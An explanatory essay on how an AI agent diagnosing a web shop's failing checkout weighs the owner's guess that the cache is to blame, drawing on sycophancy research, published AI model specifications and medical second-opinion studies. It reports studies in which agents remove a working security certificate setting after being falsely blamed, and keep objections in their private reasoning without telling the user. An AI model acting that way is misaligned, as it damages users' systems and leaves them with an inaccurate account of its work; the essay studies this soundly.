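# How much weight an AI agent should give a user's diagnostic hypothesis

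## The problem: a user asks for a diagnosis and suggests the answer

People who ask an AI agent to find out why something has gone wrong often add a guess about the cause. An AI agent here is a language model with tools that let it open files, run commands and act on the results. Suppose a user who runs a web shop tells the agent that the checkout has failed for about one order in fifty since Tuesday's update. The user asks why and adds, "I think it's the cache", without giving a reason.

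The cache keeps copies of prices and stock levels in fast memory so that the shop doesn't have to fetch them from its database at every click. The user's guess is reasonable, because if the update left outdated copies there, a customer might try to buy at a price that the database no longer accepts, and the order would fail. The agent also suspects two other causes. One is the connection pool, a fixed number of open database connections that all customers share. When every connection is busy, the next order has to wait and may time out. The other is a software library, the ready-made code that connects the shop to its payment provider, because Tuesday's update installed a new version of it. Any of these faults could cause failures that come and go.

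A *user's hypothesis* is a cause that the user proposes for the problem. Unlike the instruction "Clear the cache", the hypothesis "I think it's the cache" leaves the agent's task unchanged, which is to find out why orders fail, and adds a claim about the answer. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to test how agents handle bad advice. It adds a wrong suggestion to a task, worded as an opinion ("I think the issue is in..."), so that the original task and its correct solution stay valid.

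The user's hypothesis also differs from an observation. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026), which presents a method for diagnosing technical faults by questioning the user, gives the example of a water pump. "The pump hums but does not start" reports something the user has noticed, while "I think the non-return valve is faulty" proposes a cause. In the shop owner's message, the failures since Tuesday are an observation and the cache as their cause is a conjecture, though the owner states both in the same tone. Real bug reports mix the two as well. Wu and colleagues found that the reports in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues for testing coding agents, already contained users' diagnoses. They had a language model separate these from the description of the fault before adding their own misleading ones.

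### Diagnosis as a search

Engineers tend to describe diagnosis as a search. In Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a guide for the people who keep the company's services running, the search starts from observations and from knowledge of how the system should work. The engineer lists causes that could explain the failure, tests them, and repeats until a cause stands out. For the shop, the search might begin like this (the figures are invented for the example):

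| Possible cause | Prior | Test | Test cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cache holds outdated copies | 20% | Compare the cached prices and stock levels behind failed orders with the database | 10 minutes |
| The connection pool runs out | 40% | Match the times of failed orders against the log of busy connections | 10 minutes |
| The new library version has a fault | 30% | Install the old version on a copy of the shop and run orders through it | 60 minutes |
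| Something else | 10% | None yet | Unknown |

The *prior* is the probability that the agent gives each possible cause before it considers the user's hypothesis. The last row covers causes that aren't listed, and it matters because a list of causes is rarely complete. Marozzo and Liò's agent keeps a similar entry, but that entry can never be the final diagnosis.

*Test cost* is the time, money, computation and risk of checking one cause. The library has the highest test cost here because the failure is intermittent. With one order in fifty failing, ten orders in a row will go through about 82% of the time even if the fault is still there, so ten clean orders on the old version are very weak evidence that the library was the cause. It takes about 150 clean orders to bring that chance below 5%. The cache and the pool have lower test costs because the agent can look back at failures that have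 already happened. The difficulty of testing intermittent failures is presumably one reason the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, advises users to mention whether an error is intermittent or consistent.

The agent also has to decide when to stop searching, which depends on what the user wants. In *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, Breese and Heckerman (2013) treat diagnosis as a means to repair. The aim is to get the device working at the lowest expected cost, and the search ends when it works. By that standard, the agent could undo Tuesday's update. The failures would probably stop, but nobody would know why they had started, because undoing the update removes the new library version along with everything else that changed that day. Google tells its engineers to restore service first in a serious outage and look for the cause afterwards.

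The user in the example asked why, and so wants the *root cause*, the fault whose removal ends the problem, which is easy to confuse with its symptoms. If the new library version doesn't return its database connections, the pool will run out, and an agent that reads only the pool's log will recommend a larger pool, which would delay the next failure without fixing the fault. The priors in the table add up to 100% because they assume a single fault, as Breese and Heckerman do in their basic method, but Google's engineers warn that in large systems several factors may cause a failure only in combination.

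Sometimes an agent runs out of evidence to gather while the diagnosis is still in doubt. Marozzo and Liò describe an agent that stops when it has used up its allowance of questions, when it can find no further useful question, or when two separately formed diagnoses agree and no concrete rival remains. They add that running out of questions does not make the diagnosis certain. The agent in the shop might likewise find only a probable cause, and it should then tell the user that the cause is probable.

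### What an agent can do that a chatbot cannot

A chatbot plays a small part in this because it only lists possible causes, and the user checks them. Anthropic, for example, suggests that users of its chat service paste in a stack trace (the list of function calls that were running when a program failed) and ask for "probable root causes ranked by likelihood". If the chatbot defers to a user who suspects the cache, it moves the cache to the top of the list, and the user may waste some time checking it.

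An agent does the checking itself, and some checks change the system. Breese and Heckerman distinguish three kinds of action: observing the device, repairing a part and watching what happens, and changing the device's configuration and watching what happens. In the shop, these might be reading the pool's log, reinstalling the library, and switching the cache off for an hour. Observation leaves the shop as it was, but the other kinds of action change it and can spoil later tests, a danger that Google's engineers also point out. The most obvious way to test the user's hypothesis is to empty the cache. Every page then has to fetch its data from the database again, which makes the database busier. If the pool was the real cause, failures may become more frequent just when the agent is looking for an improvement. Restarting the whole server is an even worse test because it can clear the cache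 and reset the pool at the same time, so an hour without failures afterwards would fit either explanation.

An agent responds to the user's hypothesis through what it does, and in what order, as well as through what it writes. For example, it might promise to keep an open mind and then spend forty minutes in the cache code. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), a paper on coding agents that change too much, notes that research on models' agreement with users has mostly examined text, whereas a coding agent's response also changes software.

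Tools also let an agent recover after following a wrong suggestion. Wu and colleagues instructed agents to follow misleading suggestions every time, and the agents still solved more than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks because they could run tests and correct themselves. A chatbot that accepts a wrong cause has no such check unless the user reports that the fix failed.

### Three decisions

The agent in the example has to decide how likely the user's hypothesis is, when to test it, and what to tell the user. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, though people often treat them as a single decision about whether to trust the user. The agent might think the cache is an unlikely cause but check it early because a glance at a log would rule it out. If the only test is to empty the cache on the busiest day of the year, the agent might put it off even if the cache is the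 likely cause. Whichever cause it checks first, it can tell the user which one it expects to find.

In experiments, agents' beliefs, words and actions have diverged, often badly. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar situation, in which somebody falsely blames an agent's finished and correct work for a later problem. The study scored separately whether the agent accepted the blame, used the evidence in front of it, and damaged the work. In "verbal capitulation", the agent gives in to the accusation in words but leaves the work intact. In "silent destructive correction", it damages the work without having accepted the accusation. In one case, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a fault. The agent finds no replacement and recognises that removing the certificate setting would disable secure connections to the site, but removes it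 anyway.

Wu and colleagues found a different gap in simulated customer-service conversations, where agents often stated an objection to the user's suggestion in their written reasoning but left it out of their reply. OpenAI (2025) says in the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, that the assistant should be forthright about its knowledge, confidence and actions, and should not withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. In the shop's case, the rule doesn't determine which test comes first, but an agent that checks the cache first as a courtesy should say that it expects to find the fault in the pool.

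### Deference, sycophancy and anchoring

*Deference* here means moving towards what the user says, whether or not the move is justified. Some deference is clearly right, because the user runs the shop, may have seen a failed order, and may know things about Tuesday's update that aren't in the logs. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the user is to name the cache when it is the true cause than when it is not. By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the prior odds that the cache is the cause by this ratio. A user who blames the cache for every fault has a ratio close to one, so the message should hardly change the agent's estimate.

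*Sycophancy* is deferring to a user more than their words justify as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defines factual sycophancy in much the same way, and adds that it has to be judged by the support available at the time, because the model does not know the true answer when it responds. An agent that becomes nearly certain the cache is at fault because of five unexplained words is therefore sycophantic even if it turns out to be right, while an agent that follows a well-supported hypothesis is not sycophantic even if the hypothesis turns out to be wrong.

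Under this definition, nobody can call a response sycophantic without estimating how much weight the user's words deserved. Atwell and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by attributing the same opinion once to an unnamed third party and once to the user, then looking for an extra shift when the user is the source. The order of an agent's tests needs a similar comparison. Checking the cache first proves little, because the agent might have done so anyway. It helps to know what the same agent does with the same fault when the user offers no guess.

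*Anchoring* means staying too close to the first hypothesis considered when later evidence points elsewhere. The term comes from psychology, but the standard examples are medical. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review, describes a clinician who mistakes an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, for a heart attack and then cannot use the conflicting findings to revise the diagnosis. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* describes anchoring in terms of probability, as a clinician's final estimate staying too close to its starting value.

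Unlike sycophancy, anchoring does not depend on who proposed the hypothesis. The agent can anchor on the user's suggestion that the cache is at fault or on its own idea that the connection pool is. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, attributes 11.56% of the episodes of misalignment between them to a wrong diagnosis of the project. The most common reason for these wrong diagnoses, at 41%, was that the agent settled too quickly on a plausible interpretation and proceeded as if it had confirmed it.

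Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, draw a further distinction. Confirmation bias is a slanted search for evidence, in which someone looks for support for a hypothesis and neglects evidence against it. They argue that when a patient suggests a diagnosis and the doctor sticks to it, the final answer alone cannot show which bias was responsible, but the pattern of tests the doctor ordered can help. An agent's record of actions can help in the same way. If the agent compares the cached prices with the database, finds that they match, and still reports the cache as the cause, that looks like anchoring. If it runs one cache check after another and never opens the pool's log, its search was slanted.

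The opposite failure is to ignore a user who is right. Suppose the user had seen an outdated price on a failed order but hadn't mentioned it. If the agent dismisses the guess and checks the pool and the library first, it takes 70 minutes to reach the cache, and the shop loses orders in the meantime. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model can look less sycophantic merely because it has become more "stubborn", less willing to change its answer for anyone. A test that counts only wrongful agreement would give such a model a better score.

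### Three positions

The agent can start in one of three main ways. It can test the user's hypothesis first, and test the causes it suspects itself only if the cache is working correctly. It can rank the possible causes from the observations alone before giving the user's hypothesis any weight. Or it can treat the hypothesis as evidence that changes the probability of each cause, then test the causes in order of probability divided by the effort each test takes.

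## The case for testing the user's hypothesis first

The agent in the example has read the shop's logs and code, but the owner has run the shop for years and knows much that was never logged. The owner may have changed the cache's settings by hand on Tuesday evening. The checkout may have failed in the same way last spring and recovered when somebody emptied the cache. Or a developer may have doubled the size of the connection pool yesterday without changing the failure rate. Any of these could be why the owner wrote "I think it's the cache", even though the message mentions none of them.

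The doubled pool is the easiest of these to miss because the owner didn't name the pool as a cause. An owner who has already ruled out the pool has little reason to mention it, and the agent's 40% estimate for the pool is then far too high.

The guess doesn't have to be very reliable to change the agent's plan. Suppose this owner is twice as likely to name the cache when it is the cause as when it isn't. The probability that the cache is the cause then rises from 20% to 33%, and the pool's probability falls from 40% to 33%, provided the guess doesn't favour any of the other causes over the rest. Both take ten minutes to check, so the agent no longer has a reason to check the pool first.

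The agent could also ask why the owner suspects the cache, and compare the cached prices with the database while it waits. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to look for missing information in the context first, to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the bother of a question, and, where feasible, to ask and start preliminary work at the same time. Starting without an answer suits anyone who favours testing the user's hypothesis first, since the owner may be away from the desk or may have only a hunch that is hard to put into words.

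### What the check costs

Checking the cache first adds only two minutes on average, even if the owner knows nothing. Using the priors and test times from the table in the previous section, and assuming that each test settles its question, an agent that checks the pool, then the cache, then the library needs 40 minutes on average. Moving the cache to the front raises the average to 42 minutes. Both averages include the full 80 minutes spent when none of the three is at fault.

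The result depends heavily on which cause the owner names. If the owner had blamed the library, whose test takes an hour, running that test first would have raised the average to 70 minutes. A sensible defender of this position will therefore limit it to quick checks, or to cases where there is some sign that the owner has a reason for suspecting that cause.

A check that finds nothing is still useful. If the cache is working correctly, the pool's probability rises to 50% and the library's to 37.5%, and the agent can investigate them without wondering whether the owner was right. But a clean result rules out the hypothesis only if the test would certainly have found the fault. If the shop replaces its cached copies every few minutes, the outdated price that made an order fail at noon may be gone by three o'clock. Suppose the comparison catches four cache faults in five. A clean result then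 lowers the cache's probability from 20% to about 5%, so the agent can move on to the other causes but shouldn't rule out the cache.

The agent also needs the owner to approve commands, supply passwords and report whether customers are still complaining. An owner whose idea the agent has passed over without comment may answer slowly or end the session. Or the owner may wait for the report on the pool and then ask, "But did you check the cache?" The agent then has to do the check anyway, so postponing it has saved no work. This part of the argument is weaker than the arithmetic because it depends on guessing how a particular person will react. If the pool's log shows every connection busy at the moment of each failed order, many owners would forget about the cache.

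### Hypotheses, instructions and the wordings in between

An agent told to "check the cache first" should do so even if it thinks the cache is an unlikely cause, unless the check would do harm. The owner is paying for the work and doesn't need to support the instruction with evidence. They may want the cache ruled out before a meeting with the company that installed it. A hypothesis from the owner is a reason for the agent to change its estimate of the likely cause, but the instruction is little evidence about the cause, since people often order a check to rule out something they don't suspect.

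Many real messages lie between the two. "Could it be the cache?" raises a possibility without asserting it, and the owner will expect a reply that mentions the cache. "Have you looked at the cache?" is phrased as a question but is usually a request to look, and it leaves the timing open. "I'd start with the cache" is advice about timing. The agent should follow it unless it has a good reason to start elsewhere, in which case it can give that reason and do so.

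"It's the cache, fix it" is harder, because the instruction makes sense only if the hypothesis is true. An agent that obeys immediately may alter a working cache. It should compare the prices first and, if they match, tell the owner it found nothing to fix. OpenAI apparently saw a need for guidance on such messages. Its *Model Release Notes* say that an update to the Model Spec on August 18, 2026 clarified how its models should handle "false or unsupported premises".

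An agent can follow the instruction "Empty the cache" whether or not the cache is at fault, and the owner may have other reasons for wanting it done. The agent should warn that the database will be busier for a while, then empty the cache.

Suppose the owner pastes in a chat thread in which the shop's developer writes, "Check the cache first." Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, instructions inside quoted text have no authority by default, so the agent doesn't have to obey the developer unless the owner adopts the request. But the developer's suspicion may be better evidence of the cause than the owner's, because the developer may know more about the fault.

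### What the developers' written rules ask for

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published on October 29, 2026, lists faithfulness to human intent as the first of its five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive. By this standard, the agent shouldn't ignore the owner's guess just because it isn't an instruction. The owner wants a working checkout and an explanation, and probably also wants to know about the cache.

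That last point is the agent's inference, and OpenAI limits what a model may do with inferences. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that a model should keep what a user said apart from what it has concluded, and that a preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If the company that built the agent has told it to read the pool's log first, the agent must do so even if it thinks the owner would like the cache checked first. The agent also shouldn't treat one message about the cache as a lasting preference for future faults. When a situation is unclear or an action is expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. Cornelißen gives OpenAI's example of an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed.

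OpenAI also wants the user to make the final decision. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the company says it has models follow instructions, even when some people might disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary comparing the October 2026 version with an earlier one, summarises the company's position as letting the model warn people about a mistake while leaving the decision to them. The passage quoted there criticises a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, "risking paternalism or worse". It also tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

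An agent may not skip a check the owner ordered just because it expects the owner to regret the order. It also can't claim that the owner ordered a cache check just because the owner would probably have asked for one later. That prediction can be a reason to check the cache early, as long as the agent treats it as a prediction.

The difference between a hypothesis and an instruction matters most when a test could do damage. The 2025 Spec had a rule that the model should limit the side effects of its actions and prefer steps that are easy to reverse, and users could not override it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has since made this a user-level principle, which users can override only explicitly. The owner can therefore tell the agent to empty the cache on the busiest day of the year and accept the consequences, but saying "I think it's the cache" doesn't give the agent permission to do so.

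Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new Spec tells the model not to say what it thinks people want to hear. In the 2025 version, which was more specific, OpenAI wrote that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that the assistant "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user". Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the older wording is probably still a fair guide to the company's intentions.

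The rule about phrasing, taken literally, would require the agent to give the same diagnosis whether or not the owner mentions the cache, which would be a mistake if the owner's words are evidence. The word "solely" in the other rule leaves room for the agent to change its mind because the owner probably knows something, rather than to be agreeable. Neither rule concerns the order of tests, so an agent that checks the cache first, finds nothing wrong and reports that the pool is at fault has followed both.

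*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, gives similar guidance. It separates a user's immediate desires, which Claude should interpret neither too literally nor too liberally, from the final goals behind them. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should respect the user's wishes and try to fix it that way. For the shop, the agent should follow an instruction to check the cache first, say so if it doubts the cache is the cause, and mention the busy connection pool if it comes across it.

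Anthropic's constitution also deals with sycophancy. Amanda Askell, one of its lead authors, told Axios that it is all right to say something hard to hear if it isn't harsh, and that doing so is a way of caring for the person (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026).

These documents describe what the companies want, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The documents support checking the cache first when the owner asks for it. When the owner only suspects the cache, they permit the agent to start there but don't require it.

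### Asking patients what they think is wrong

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient arrives with a theory. Medical schools, particularly in Britain, teach students to ask about a patient's "ideas, concerns and expectations", and the ideas include what the patient thinks is causing the illness. Pendleton and colleagues helped establish this approach in *The Consultation* (1984), a book on teaching doctors how to talk with patients.

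The reasons for asking patients about their own diagnosis are similar to the reasons for taking the shop owner seriously. A patient with headaches who says "I think it's my blood pressure" may be repeating something a neighbour said, or may have stopped taking blood pressure tablets in March. The doctor can find out by asking, and can measure the patient's blood pressure in a minute or two. Even a normal reading answers the question that prompted the visit, and the patient may then be more willing to consider another explanation.

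Some evidence suggests that these conversations affect treatment. In *Patients' ideas, concerns, and expectations (ICE) in general practice*, Matthys and colleagues (2009) studied consultations in Belgium and found that doctors prescribed fewer new medicines when patients voiced such views. The study was observational, so the patients who spoke up may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. It also measured prescribing, and a doctor can prescribe less without diagnosing any better.

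The medical parallel supports only part of the case. Students learn to ask for the patient's idea and respond to it, but not to test it before everything else. A doctor who hears the blood pressure theory but suspects a brain bleed will send the patient for a scan. Patients can also feel symptoms such as headaches, while the shop owner has no such direct access to the cache. The habit that carries over most easily is asking why the person suspects a particular cause and making sure the final explanation addresses it.

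### Can an agent test first without believing first?

The main objection to this position is that testing the cache first will bias the agent toward blaming it. The agent spends its first ten minutes looking for cache faults, so anything odd it finds there looks like the answer. Defenders reply that an agent can test a hypothesis first without thinking it the most likely. A driver whose car won't start may check the fuel gauge first because it only takes a second, even when fairly sure the battery is dead. Likewise, the agent can give the cache a 20% probability of being at fault, check it first, and change that figure only in response to what it finds.

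The reply assumes, first, that the agent will interpret the result fairly. Suppose it examines 60 failed orders and finds outdated prices behind three of them. If one successful order in twenty also had an outdated price behind it, the finding is no evidence that the cache caused the failures, so the agent has to check successful orders too. It also has to decide in advance what result would count against the cache. Otherwise a series of quick cache checks can turn into confirmation bias.

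A second assumption is that doing the check doesn't change how the agent judges the other causes. This is a big assumption for a language model, which produces each step from the text in its context. After a cache check, that text includes the owner's guess, pages of cache code and the agent's notes on how a cache can fail. It may include almost nothing about the pool. The agent can write down its probabilities before it starts, but that helps only if it goes back to them afterwards.

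The owner also has to understand that the agent checking the cache first doesn't mean it agrees with them. An owner who takes it as agreement may start complaining to the company that installed the cache. The agent can prevent this by saying which cause it expects to find, but owners can't rely on it to do so, since the agents that Wu and colleagues tested often didn't voice their objections.

Finally, the defenders' reply works only if the first test preserves the evidence for the other causes. Comparing cached prices with the database meets this condition, whereas emptying the cache destroys some of that evidence.

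## The case for an independent diagnosis first: evidence from clinical second opinions

A patient who seeks a second opinion hopes to learn something the first doctor couldn't tell them. If the second doctor reads the first one's conclusion and goes along with it, the patient still has only one independent judgement. Similarly, the shop owner already suspects the cache and gains little from an agent that starts out suspecting it too.

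People who take this view want the agent to list the possible causes and give each a probability from the observations alone, before it considers how far the user's guess should change those probabilities. The guess still counts, but it can't influence how the agent reads the evidence.

### Why agreement tells less when one judge copies the other

In the earlier example, the owner's guess doubles the odds that the cache is at fault, raising the probability from 20% to 33%. Suppose the agent investigates without having heard the guess. It blames the cache 60% of the time when the cache is at fault and 15% of the time when it isn't, so a verdict blaming the cache has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the agent reaches that verdict, the odds rise from 2:4 to 8:4, and the probability rises from 33% to 67%.

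An agent that always repeats the owner's guess leaves the probability that the guess is right at 33%. An agent that copies half the time and judges for itself the other half will endorse a right guess 80% of the time and a wrong one 57.5% of the time. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 and raises the probability to 41%. Its disagreement is as informative as a fully independent agent's, because it never disagrees while copying. But it disagrees only half as often, so the owner gets fewer warnings.

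The calculation assumes that the two judges make independent mistakes, but they can share mistakes even if neither has heard the other's diagnosis. If the owner and the agent both rely on a monitoring page that miscounts cache errors, the faulty count may lead both to blame the cache.

Under Bayes' rule, the order in which evidence arrives doesn't matter, so a perfect reasoner would have no need to put off hearing the user's guess. The case for waiting is therefore that an imperfect reasoner may count the guess twice. Suppose the guess raises the probability that the cache is at fault to 33%, and the agent, now thinking about caches, reads a neutral log entry as doubling the odds. The agent then puts the probability at 50%, although the log entry added no information.

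### How often a second opinion changes the diagnosis

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such et al., 2017) compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after they were referred to the Mayo Clinic. Physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care made the referrals in 2009 and 2010. The final diagnosis was the same as the referral diagnosis in 12% of cases, a more precise version of it in 66%, and distinctly different in 21%.

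In most cases the first diagnosis was correct but not specific enough, and the clinic refined it, so the 12% figure doesn't mean that the first clinician was wrong in the other 88% of cases. In the shop example, "something is wrong with the database" might become "the pool runs out because the new library keeps its connections open".

Even the 21% is weak evidence of how often primary care gets a diagnosis wrong, because clinicians mostly refer patients whose symptoms they can't explain. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021) puts the general rate of diagnostic error at about 5%. At that rate, a practice that saw 1,000 patients would misdiagnose 50. If it referred half of those 50, because something didn't fit, and a tenth of the other 950, then 120 patients would reach the specialist, 25 of them with a wrong diagnosis. The error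 rate among referred patients would be 21%, the same as at the Mayo Clinic, even though the practice diagnosed 95% of its patients correctly.

Results from other clinics vary widely, as one would expect if selection matters this much. *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions* (Lenza et al., 2017) found that the first and second diagnoses agreed for 53% of 485 patients with back and neck problems. The review *Second opinions for spinal surgery* reports both that figure and 96% agreement in another study. In *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, the second opinion changed the diagnosis in a way that mattered for treatment in 13 of 120 cancer cases. The rate ranged from 3% for colorectal cancer to 17% for head and neck cancers. When patients sought the second opinion themselves, it changed the diagnosis in 13% to 15% of cases, according to the review *Patient-initiated second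 medical consultations*.

In *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, 147 of 173 patients arrived without a diagnosis, and the second opinion produced one for only 21 of them. Of the 26 who arrived with a diagnosis, two left with a new one.

A second opinion that changes a diagnosis doesn't always correct it. Lenza and colleagues compared the first surgeon's diagnosis with one that an orthopaedic surgeon and a rehabilitation specialist agreed on. When the two diagnoses differed, at least one was wrong or incomplete, but the comparison can't show which. These studies show that a second look at a puzzling case often turns up something new. But in an ordinary referral the second clinician knows what the first one thought, so the studies can't show whether a second look would turn up more without that knowledge.

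### Pathologists who saw an earlier diagnosis

Skin pathology allows a cleaner test, because many pathologists can read the same slide. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore et al., 2022) describes a randomised trial with 149 dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin diseases under the microscope. Each read 18 biopsies of melanocytic lesions, growths of pigment cells that range from harmless moles to invasive melanoma. At least a year later, they read the same slides again. According to *Want a second opinion?*, UCLA Health's account of the trial, they didn't know they had seen the slides before.

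For a random selection of slides, the pathologists now saw a real diagnosis by another qualified dermatopathologist, which was always either more severe or less severe than their own first reading. For the rest, the researchers told them that no earlier diagnosis was available. These slides served as the baseline, since pathologists sometimes change their minds unprompted. Compared with that baseline, pathologists who saw a more severe diagnosis were 52% more likely to raise the severity of their own, and those who saw a less severe diagnosis were 38% more likely to lower it.

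These shifts may be reasonable, since a qualified colleague's diagnosis is evidence and ignoring it would be a mistake. More worryingly, pathologists also gave way when their first reading had been right. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that seeing a colleague's more severe diagnosis nearly doubled the chance that they would abandon a correct reading for a more severe one. Among pathologists whose first reading had been wrong, the chance of switching to a more severe one rose by 46%. The margins of error overlap, so the two groups may not differ, but there is no sign that pathologists resisted better when they were right.

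They also couldn't tell how much the earlier diagnosis affected them. Before the trial, 31% had said they don't take first reports into account. MDedge reports that a less severe diagnosis swayed this group almost exactly as much as the others. A more severe one seemed to sway them somewhat less, but the difference could have been due to chance. An agent's claim to have considered the logs with an open mind may be no more reliable.

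In this trial the earlier diagnosis always conflicted with the pathologist's own first reading. The trial therefore can't show how seeing a first opinion affects accuracy overall, which also depends on cases where the two agree.

Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022) come closer to answering that in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*. They compared three ways of diagnosing 100 biopsies: a single reader, a panel of three readers blinded to each other's diagnoses, and a panel of three in which the second and third readers saw the earlier diagnoses. Each panel's diagnosis was the majority's, or the middle one if all three differed. A diagnosis counted as accurate if it fell in the same class as the one three leading experts had agreed on. Single readers were accurate 65.3% of the time, blinded panels 69.2% and unblinded panels 69.9%. Second opinions therefore improved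 accuracy slightly, and by about the same amount with or without blinding.

Blinding reduced how often the readers agreed. All three put the lesion in the same class in 50% of blinded panels and 60% of unblinded ones. When the panel's diagnosis was wrong, the three readers were unanimous in 19% of blinded panels and 30% of unblinded ones. Third readers were also more confident when their diagnosis matched the first two readers'.

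A rough calculation from these percentages suggests that unanimous panels were wrong about 12% of the time when blinded and about 15% when unblinded. Unanimity was therefore less reliable without blinding, as in the shop example, but the difference is much smaller here. The bigger practical benefit of blinding is that errors were more often accompanied by disagreement. Among panels that got the diagnosis wrong, 81% of the blinded ones had at least one dissenter, compared with 70% of the unblinded ones.

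This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the two kinds of panel drew on different, though similarly experienced, groups of pathologists. The pathologists' skill matters as well as their independence. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, an earlier study of 240 such lesions, found that errors were fewest when every reviewer had specialist training in skin pathology and most frequent when none had. Similarly, not hearing the owner's guess won't make an agent useful to the shop if it knows little about payment software.

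### One suggested diagnosis

The pathologists had all the evidence on the slide, but a doctor with a new patient has to decide what to ask and examine, and a suggested diagnosis can influence those choices. The agent in the shop is in the doctor's position because it has to choose which logs to open.

Meyer and colleagues tested this with a patient simulator, a mannequin that breathes, has a pulse and speaks with the voice of a doctor in another room. The "patient" had chest pain and was having a heart attack. When asked why he had come, he said that his family doctor had called it a medical emergency, a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), depending on the participant's group. The only other difference was that participants who heard the wrong diagnosis, pulmonary embolism, had five minutes instead of four.

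Among 156 medical students, 92% recognised the heart attack when they heard no diagnosis, 94% when they heard the right one, and only 27% when they heard the wrong one. Among 44 physicians, the recognition rate fell from 95% to 65%.

The physicians who had heard "pulmonary embolism" were more likely to examine the patient's legs, where such clots often form, and about half of them ordered a blood test for clots, compared with 17% of the other physicians. Even so, 21 of these 23 physicians either named the heart attack or ordered the full electrocardiogram that would probably have revealed it. Only 54% of the misled students did either, compared with 98% of the students who had heard no diagnosis. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the students' failure, because those who had listed the typical features of heart attack pain on a questionnaire were no more likely than the other students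 to ask the patient about them.

The physicians' result is mildly reassuring for the agent, because an agent that checks the cache at the owner's suggestion but always reads the pool's log as well has a similar safeguard. The experiment was also bound to make suggestions look bad, since participants did so well without one that a correct suggestion could hardly improve their performance, while a wrong one could make it much worse.

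In a smaller experiment with harder cases, a wrong suggestion did no measurable harm. *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022) tested medical interns in the Netherlands on six referral letters. Two letters contained only the patient's main complaint, two added a correct diagnosis and two added a plausible but wrong one. The 39 interns in the main analysis scored 0.46 out of 1 without a suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The interns' confidence also hardly changed.

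The interns did consider fewer alternatives. When they later listed other possible diagnoses, they gave an average of 1.85 without a suggestion, 1.52 after a correct one and 1.42 after a wrong one. A shorter list may be harmless, or even efficient, if it still includes the right diagnosis. The effect also varied by case. Only 2 of 12 interns recognised a twisted ovary without a suggestion, compared with 6 of 12 when the letter mentioned it. But all 12 recognised heart failure without a suggestion, and only 11 of 16 did when the letter suggested it. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions, though the first case illustrates how a suggestion can supply a cause the diagnostician would not have considered.

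The two experiments may have had different results because Staal and colleagues put the case information in a letter, whereas participants in the simulator had to ask for it and had little time. If the harm comes mainly from questions that go unasked, an agent that has to gather its own information is more at risk than a reader who is given it. This explanation is a conjecture, because the studies also differed in their cases, size and participants. A language model shown a clinician's reasoning might also respond quite differently from a person.

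In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) found no detectable sign that doctors accept wrong suggestions more readily after a run of correct ones. They tested 38 hospital doctors training in internal medicine. Half judged four cases with correct suggestions and then four with wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. But the doctors could check the suggestions only against the case descriptions, so they may not have noticed that the source was reliable. An agent that has seen the owner's last four guesses confirmed by successful repairs has a better reason to trust the fifth.

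The doctors accepted 80% of the correct suggestions. The paper states that they also accepted 52% of the wrong ones, but its average scores imply about 41%. Using the lower figure, doctors were about twice as likely to accept a correct suggestion as a wrong one. If a suggestion had a 50% chance of being right, a doctor's agreement would therefore raise that chance to only 66%. In a pilot study, similar doctors who saw no suggestions correctly diagnosed 82% of the cases that were later shown with a wrong suggestion. Most of these cases were therefore within such doctors' ability, and the wrong suggestions probably caused some of the errors.

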